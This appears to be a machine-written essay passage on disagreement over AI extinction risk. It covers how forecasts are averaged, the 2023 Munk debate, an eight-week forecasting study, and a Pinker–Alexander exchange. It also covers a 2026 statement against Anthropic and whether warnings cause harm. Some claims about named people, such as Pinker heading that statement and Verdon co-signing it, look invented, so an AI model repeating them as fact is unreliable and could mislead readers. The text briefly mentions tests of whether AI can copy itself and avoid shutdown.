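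If you think one of the three experts is right but have no idea which, the arithmetic mean is correct, because you have a one in three chance of facing each risk. The geometric mean handles new evidence better. If all three experts learn something that doubles their odds, their combined odds double too, which isn't generally true of the arithmetic mean.

The geometric mean has a serious drawback for estimates of AI catastrophe, because it depends heavily on whether people answer 0.01 percent or 0.0001 percent, and hardly anyone can tell those probabilities apart. A single answer of 0 from the 738 people who replied in 2022 would make the combined estimate zero. An analyst could replace the zeros with a small number, but if a quarter of the answers are zeros, choosing 0.0001 percent instead of 0.1 percent divides the combined odds by more than five. Readers learn more from the spread of answers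 than from any single average.

### The Munk Debate

In June 2023 a Canadian audience voted on whether AI research and development "poses an existential threat". Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion, against LeCun and Mitchell. Before the debate, 67 percent agreed with the motion and 33 percent disagreed, and 92 percent said they were prepared to change their minds. Afterwards the vote was 64 to 36, which Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records as a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

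The audience vote in Bengio and Tegmark's debate on AI x-risk is weak evidence that their opponents persuaded anyone. Von Wendt (2023) explains in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system failed at the end, so the organisers asked for the second vote by email, and that he didn't know how many people replied. The result would have been the same if nobody had changed their mind but supporters of the motion had been an eighth less likely to answer the email.

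Munk Debates (2023) also reported that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but that doesn't follow from a net swing of 3 points. The swing would also have been 3 points if 20 percent of the audience had switched to LeCun's side and 17 percent had switched away from it.

The probabilities were no more reliable than the votes. LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million, 10,000 times lower than the "<0.01%" in the lists. Mitchell wouldn't give a number. Von Wendt at first listed Bengio's estimate of the risk as 10 to 50 percent. Bengio explained in the comments that this was the probability of superhuman AI, based on a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

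The motion didn't specify how large a risk had to be to count as a threat, so someone who put the risk at 1 percent could have voted either way.

Von Wendt, who supported Bengio and Tegmark, suspected that Mitchell had helped LeCun by being more dismissive than he was. LeCun accepted that superintelligence was possible and could be dangerous, but said nobody would be stupid enough to build an unsafe one. Mitchell thought AI would be subhuman for a long time, so LeCun may have looked moderate by comparison. Von Wendt calls this highly speculative. If he is right, a near-zero answer could change opinions without convincing anybody, because it extends the range of views and makes the answers next to it look reasonable.

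### Eight weeks of argument

A much longer argument also changed few minds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the sceptics as nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the 2022 tournament. The worried participants were safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and other effective altruists had recommended them.

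For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. They all estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an "existential catastrophe", meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the end | Range at the end |
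|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even after the discussion, the most worried sceptic gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the other group. Because of this gap, the median of all 22 final answers, 2.2 percent, falls between the two groups and matches nobody's opinion. The mean is about 12 percent.

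Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one more raised theirs only to correct a typing error.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But one commenter noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried group's arguments left out the point with which that group had begun its own summary, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right.

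Rosenberg and colleagues also had the participants look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a demonstration would persuade them more than theory did, and the worried group would be reassured if years went by without one. But the participants expected the answer to shrink the gap between the estimates of a typical pair, one from each group, only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

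Someone with a very low estimate should think it unlikely that they will ever hold a much higher one. A consistent estimate equals the average of the estimates a person might hold later, weighted by likelihood, so a sceptic at 0.12 percent can give at most a 0.6 percent chance of ever reaching 20 percent. Anyone who thinks they might well be persuaded should already have a higher estimate.

The groups agreed about more than their medians suggest. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would beat people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance and the worried group a 40 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected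 this by 2450. Much of the dispute was about how fast the world changes. The sceptics assumed that change is usually slow, while the worried group reasoned from what happened to large animals when humans arrived.

They also disagreed about how common dangerous goals would be in AI systems, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments. Another commenter thought this distrust was justified, and that an argument that doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records is probably not strong enough. The commenter's point would be more convincing if the superforecasters had a better record on AI.

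For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. This may be sensible, since trusted colleagues who change their minds have probably learned something. It also means each group could be waiting for its own members to change their minds first. When the study appeared in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), its subtitle referred to the "limits" of this kind of collaboration instead of its "potential and pitfalls", as the original had.

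### Pinker and Alexander

The best-known argument of autumn 2026 began on 20 September, when Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough calling people like him paranoid and preposterous, and offered to debate him "anywhere, anytime". Many podcasters and debating societies offered to host the debate.

Pinker declined six days later in an open letter. He compared the challenge to a duel and said he would fire his pistol into the ground. He wrote that debates with an audience vote reduce a complex issue to two sides and reward clever put-downs, and that the result depends on who buys tickets. He had taken part in only one, which he won, and he didn't think it had taught anyone much. He apologised for any offence, praised Alexander's brilliance and said the two of them agreed on almost everything.

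Alexander answered on 6 October. He conceded that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had proposed one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been dishonourable and he wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on stage. He then replied to Pinker's arguments one at a time. Quillette published Pinker's response on 23 November and estimated its reading time at 52 minutes.

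Neither man conceded the main point, but Robbins, who scored the exchange in a satirical review, found "more evasion than quarrel". Both think AI is dangerous and needs regulation, and neither wants a ban. Alexander puts the chance of extinction at 25 to 30 percent and Pinker thinks such numbers are worthless, but by Robbins's account they would vote the same way on the broadest policy questions. They might still disagree about how strict the rules should be, the subject of most of the political fighting.

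### Low numbers and strict policies

Pinker had already acted on some of this agreement. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Pinker's name tops the list of signatories. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

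Marcus signed it, and so did Dietterich, who had refused to take part in Grace's survey. Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories also included Verdon, the accelerationist known as Beff Jezos. They signed alongside Soares, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, and Roman Yampolskiy, who has put the chance of doom above 99 percent.

Soares and Verdon didn't need to agree about the risk to sign the statement, because it makes several accusations. Soares could sign because it accuses Anthropic of racing towards superintelligence, and Verdon because it accuses the company of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". A signature shows that someone distrusts Anthropic, but it reveals very little about their p(doom).

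Many of the sceptics in the 2023 study found their own low forecasts alarming, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity as they would to a 25 percent chance. LeCun and Mitchell drew different conclusions from their low estimates. In von Wendt's summary, LeCun worried that too much caution would stifle innovation, while Mitchell worried that talk of extinction would distract people from the harm AI was already doing.

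Politicians can use a dismissal of AI risk to reject regulation altogether. On 14 September, President Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026) and rejected calls for new rules. Less than three weeks later, he announced a federal AI task force (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). By early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave America far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).

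Later that month he still told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). None of these remarks contains a probability. His tone changed much more in two months than his opposition to strict rules did, so neither measures how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups are spreading the claim that warnings about AI are a paid influence campaign, and that several politicians and even the White House have accepted it. Johnston isn't neutral, since he runs a group that campaigns against AI companies' conduct and signed the statement about Anthropic, but he concedes that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings too. People who dismiss the warnings don't always join such attacks. Marcus,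 for example, defended Coxon in part of his September essay against what he called lies about Coxon's career.

### Do warnings do harm?

LeCun thinks the warnings themselves are dangerous. He told Axios that a small proportion of high school students are "actually kind of depressed" because they have read that AI will cause human extinction, and he called such talk "extremely destructive". He didn't cite a study. Some teenagers are probably frightened, given how many people saw Coxon's post, but we can't tell from his remark how many are or how badly it affects them.

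Pinker's version of the argument, in *Enlightenment Now*, is that people who hear constant predictions of doom may become fatalistic, decide that nothing can save humanity and stop trying. He cited a survey by Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, who asked people in four English-speaking countries about threats to humanity. About half agreed that the outlook is so bleak that people should concentrate on taking care of themselves and their loved ones. But more than three-quarters agreed that we need to change our way of life to create a better future. Many people must have agreed with both, so fear of the future doesn't seem to rule out wanting to improve it.

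The lower estimates that some worried participants gave in 2023 are a small piece of evidence against fatalism. One participant went from 60 percent to 30, partly because they thought public concern had made governments more likely to slow AI down. If that was right, the warnings had helped reduce the risk. But this was only a judgment, and the participants who made it were already sympathetic to the warnings.

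Harm to the audience is also no evidence that a warning is false, since a correct diagnosis may depress a patient. *Enlightenment Now* also complains that preparing for imaginary disasters wastes resources. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) objects that this begs the question, since whether the money is wasted depends on whether the risk is serious. Whether the fear is justified depends on the same thing. Frightening teenagers about a one-in-a-million risk harms them for almost no benefit, but if the risk is 10 percent, a good deal of anxiety would be justified if it led to a response that worked.

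Some of the fear is avoidable, however large the risk is. Including Hubinger's remark that existing models pose a low risk would have kept some readers from believing that the chatbot on their phone might be about to kill them, without weakening his warning about later systems.
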